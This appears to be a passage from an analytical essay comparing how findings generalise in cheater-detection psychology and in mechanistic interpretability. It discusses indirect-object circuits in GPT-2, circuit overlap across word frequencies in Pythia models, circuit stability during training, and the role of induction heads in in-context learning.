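*Impaired memory for cooperative interaction partners in borderline personality disorder*, a 2020 study, seems to contradict this, but its raw scores do not separate memory from guessing. Participants correctly classified untrustworthy-looking cheaters more often than trustworthy-looking ones (average scores of 41.3 and 25.7), and trustworthy-looking cooperators more often than untrustworthy-looking ones (38.2 and 23.3). People who have forgotten what someone did tend to guess from the face, as the 2016 participants did, and such guesses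 will be right more often for untrustworthy-looking cheaters and trustworthy-looking cooperators. The 2016 researchers used a statistical model to separate these guesses from memory.

*Memory and metamemory for social interactions* reports that people also believe they remember cheaters better, but that belief is not evidence that they do. None of this rules out a module, but the case for one still depends unusually heavily on a single puzzle.

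### When both names repeat

Wang and colleagues' algorithm for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, which is to discard the repeated name and output the other, has no answer if both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore added "Mary was happy" to the usual prompt, just before John gives someone a drink. Another version added a third "Mary". They measured the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on 200 prompts of each type:

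| Prompt | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model still made "Mary" about eight times as probable as "John" when both names occurred twice, so the algorithm cannot fully explain the model's behavior. The circuit did better than the model, so it also failed to reproduce that behavior faithfully.

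Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to how researchers test circuits. Only "John" repeats in the original prompts, so Wang and colleagues had found that only the second "John" needed a connection to the heads that detect repetition. Testing the circuit means ablating every other connection, including those from the second "Mary". The remaining heads can then detect only that "John" has repeated, so they suppress the wrong answer every time. In the full model, the same heads receive information about both names, and some attend to both about equally.

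When Nainani and colleagues looked for the circuits the model uses on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads. They needed to add only ten connections for each extra "Mary", which brought the circuits to a little under 80 per cent of the model's score. Their conclusion that the circuit generalises surprisingly well is fair for the heads, because path patching picked out the same ones again. The overlap in connections, 92 and 85 per cent, is less informative, because they built the new circuits by adding to the old one.

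The description of what the heads do generalised less well. When more than one name repeats, the model has to choose which to suppress, and it does this better when the right answer comes first in the sentence. One early head attends mainly to whichever name came first. The original algorithm has no such step, and nobody could have discovered it from prompts in which only one name repeats.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

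*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether finding different circuits for different sets of prompts means that a model uses different mechanisms for them. The task stays the same while the words change. A model is given five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands, according to how often each word occurs in the models' training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands.

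The study used five models from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. It extracted three circuits for each model and condition, using new words each time, for a total of 75 circuits. The extraction method goes through the connections between components and removes each one that makes little difference to the output.

Most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with word frequency. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366 (the connections two circuits share, divided by all the connections in either). Repeating the extraction within one band gave an overlap of just 0.385. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in four of the five models.

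Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences matter by running each circuit on words from the other bands. They also built a case in which the mechanisms really do differ, by training small transformers to follow a cue at the start of the prompt. With one cue, the answer was a word copied from the prompt. With the other, it came from a table the model had memorised in training. Before extracting the circuits, they checked for separate mechanisms by looking for a double dissociation. Six of the ten models learned both rules and passed this check. In those six, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks after the first layer did the reverse.

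| | Word bands, largest Pythia model | Copying and memorised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same condition | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Overlap, different conditions | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy on the circuit's own condition | 88% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy on another condition | 86% | 57.7% |

Circuits for the two rules failed to transfer, with accuracy not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Circuits for different word bands transferred with little loss, although they shared less than half their connections. Circuits from repeated extractions on the same band transferred almost perfectly. The ratio of accuracy on new words to accuracy on the original ones averaged between 0.990 and 1.017, depending on the model.

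The largest model had one exception to the averages. Its circuits from the rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on common words, while those from the more common bands scored only 71.7 per cent on rare words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the smaller circuits leave out connections that the larger ones keep. The explanation is plausible, because the asymmetry mostly reversed in a second task, matching verbs to their subjects, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. Even if size explains the gap, the circuits are not interchangeable, because those from the more common bands lose so much accuracy on rare words.

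A further measure needs more caution. Starting from the core of connections found in all five conditions, they added the connections they call specific to one band and calculated

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other bands / gain on the circuit's own band.

The result was between 81 and 97 per cent, depending on the model. But in every model, the gain on a circuit's own band matches the entire gap between the core and the complete circuit, even though the paper reports elsewhere that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing. The calculation therefore seems to have included connections shared with some of the other bands, which would help on those bands too. Running whole circuits on other bands avoids this problem. The problem also doesn't affect the paper's finding that, in the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of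 the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the accuracy missing from the core.

Before concluding that two circuits are separate mechanisms, researchers should extract each circuit several times and run it on the other's task, keeping only the connections in the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. Doing so raised the core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points in this study and would hide most differences. Even with only the circuit's connections kept, the test can miss small differences, and it cannot detect two mechanisms that use the same connections at different words in the prompt.

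### The same algorithm in different heads

A circuit might also disappear as training continues. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Performance stayed steady as individual heads gained and lost their functions. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The head that did most to continue sequences such as "11, 12" lost this behaviour late in training, just as another head acquired more of it.

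Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the algorithm for the indirect-object task depended on the expected types of head. In the models that learned the task, the scores remained fairly stable once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that act directly on the output. A claim about the algorithm therefore holds for longer during training than a claim that a particular head moves names, which may be true of only one checkpoint. But scores of this size leave room for other processes that might change unnoticed.

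The algorithm in the Pythia models differs slightly from the one in GPT-2 small. Some heads in GPT-2 small reduce the logit of the right name, whereas heads of a similar type in Pythia help by reducing the logit of the wrong one. The Pythia models also share a design and a training text, so similar results across them are poor evidence about models trained on other text.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to check whether two models work alike without first describing how either works. They alter the parts of each model that lie outside its circuit, producing variants that should still use the same algorithm. Then they test whether a model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other model. If s is the number of times its own variant is at least as close, over n rounds of two comparisons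 each, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If both models use the same algorithm, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If a model always resembles its own variant more, s is 2n and the score is 0.

The first test of the method used transformers built to run six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting-based algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting-based and counting-based ones. When the task was identifying indirect objects, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. These results fit the differences researchers had found by hand, but a shared design and training data could also give models in one family similar activations. The method also needs a circuit to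 start from. If that circuit leaves out something important, altering the rest of the model to create variants may change the algorithm they are meant to preserve.

### What induction heads explain

In 2022, induction heads looked like one of the most general discoveries in the field. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. After one mention of "Harry Potter", for example, it makes "Potter" a more likely prediction whenever "Harry" appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues suggested in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones.

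Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed in the same short period that in-context learning suddenly improved, and changes to the architecture that shifted the timing of one also shifted the other. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP blocks, but only correlational for large ones.

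Their claim also depended on how they measured in-context learning. They compared a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Many other researchers use the term for few-shot learning, in which a model sees several examples of a task and then does a new case of the same task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) measured both kinds of learning in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. It compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose average output on a task can make a model perform that task even when the labels in its examples have been shuffled.

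A head that scores highly as an induction head tends to score fairly highly as a function vector head, and vice versa. Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled each type while sparing the top 2 per cent of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads harmed few-shot learning about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads harmed it substantially. On the older measure, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

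The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads for their attention to repeated random tokens. Testing on separate tasks reduces this advantage but does not remove it. Still, the selection cannot explain why induction heads mattered no more than random ones. The 2022 result holds for the measure and the small models that produced it, but extending it to few-shot learning in larger models was a mistake. Even simple copying depends on induction heads more in some models than in others. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), disabling the strongest induction head clearly impaired copying in three small models but had a weak or undetectable effect in the GPT-2 family.

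Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function vector heads had started as induction heads, and suggested that copying might be a step towards few-shot learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this link by changing the training. They trained a billion-parameter model in the usual way, and another with a training signal that left out every token it could have copied from earlier in the text, about 32 per cent of the total.

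The altered model was 66 per cent less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences. Yet on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as giving the capital of Egypt after seeing those of Greece and China, its accuracy averaged 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 for the ordinary model. When the right answer never appeared among the examples, the altered model did better, averaging 22.1 per cent compared with 15.1. Few-shot learning therefore does not require strong induction heads to form suddenly. Weaker ones did form in the altered model, so some copying may still be necessary.

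### The assumptions behind a general claim

An ablation shows what happens when researchers change a specific part in a specific way on specific prompts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as an example. If changing some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests, that shows the change has an effect under the conditions tested, but the model may have other mechanisms for refusing, and the change may not work against a new way of tricking the model.

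For claims beyond the cases tested, Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the exact quantity they are estimating, the kinds of intervention they used, and which other explanations would have produced the same results. A general claim also needs an assumption about what stays the same in the new setting. They point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate them. The original indirect object prompts had the same defect because the repeated name was always the wrong answer. Researchers therefore could not use those prompts to distinguish a rule for discarding repeated names from a more complicated rule for choosing between names.

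Psychologists make similar assumptions when they generalise from students to people in general. The Shiwiar study was valuable because it varied schooling and literacy, which had usually accompanied good performance on reasoning tests.

### What can be repeated, and at what cost

Testing a network on thousands of new prompts costs very little. Extracting Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits took about 736 hours of computing on graphics processors, which a university can afford. But testing GPT-2 small on more prompts only makes an estimate about that one trained network more precise, and provides no evidence about another network. Researchers rarely retrain a large model from a different random start because it is so expensive.

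In psychology, by contrast, even an ordinary experiment with a hundred students tests whether a finding extends beyond one mind, because each participant is a separate individual with a separate upbringing. But each person will answer only a few questions, and someone who has worked out the selection task cannot attempt it afresh. Isolated populations are hard to reach and becoming rarer, and patients with injuries like R.M.'s are rarer still.

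The largest difference is in how far researchers can control experience. Şahin and colleagues trained a model with most of the incentive to copy removed, then looked at which abilities still developed. The equivalent experiment on cheater detection would require raising children without any exposure to exchange. Comparing cultures is the nearest substitute, but it can't provide a group without that exposure because every known culture trades.
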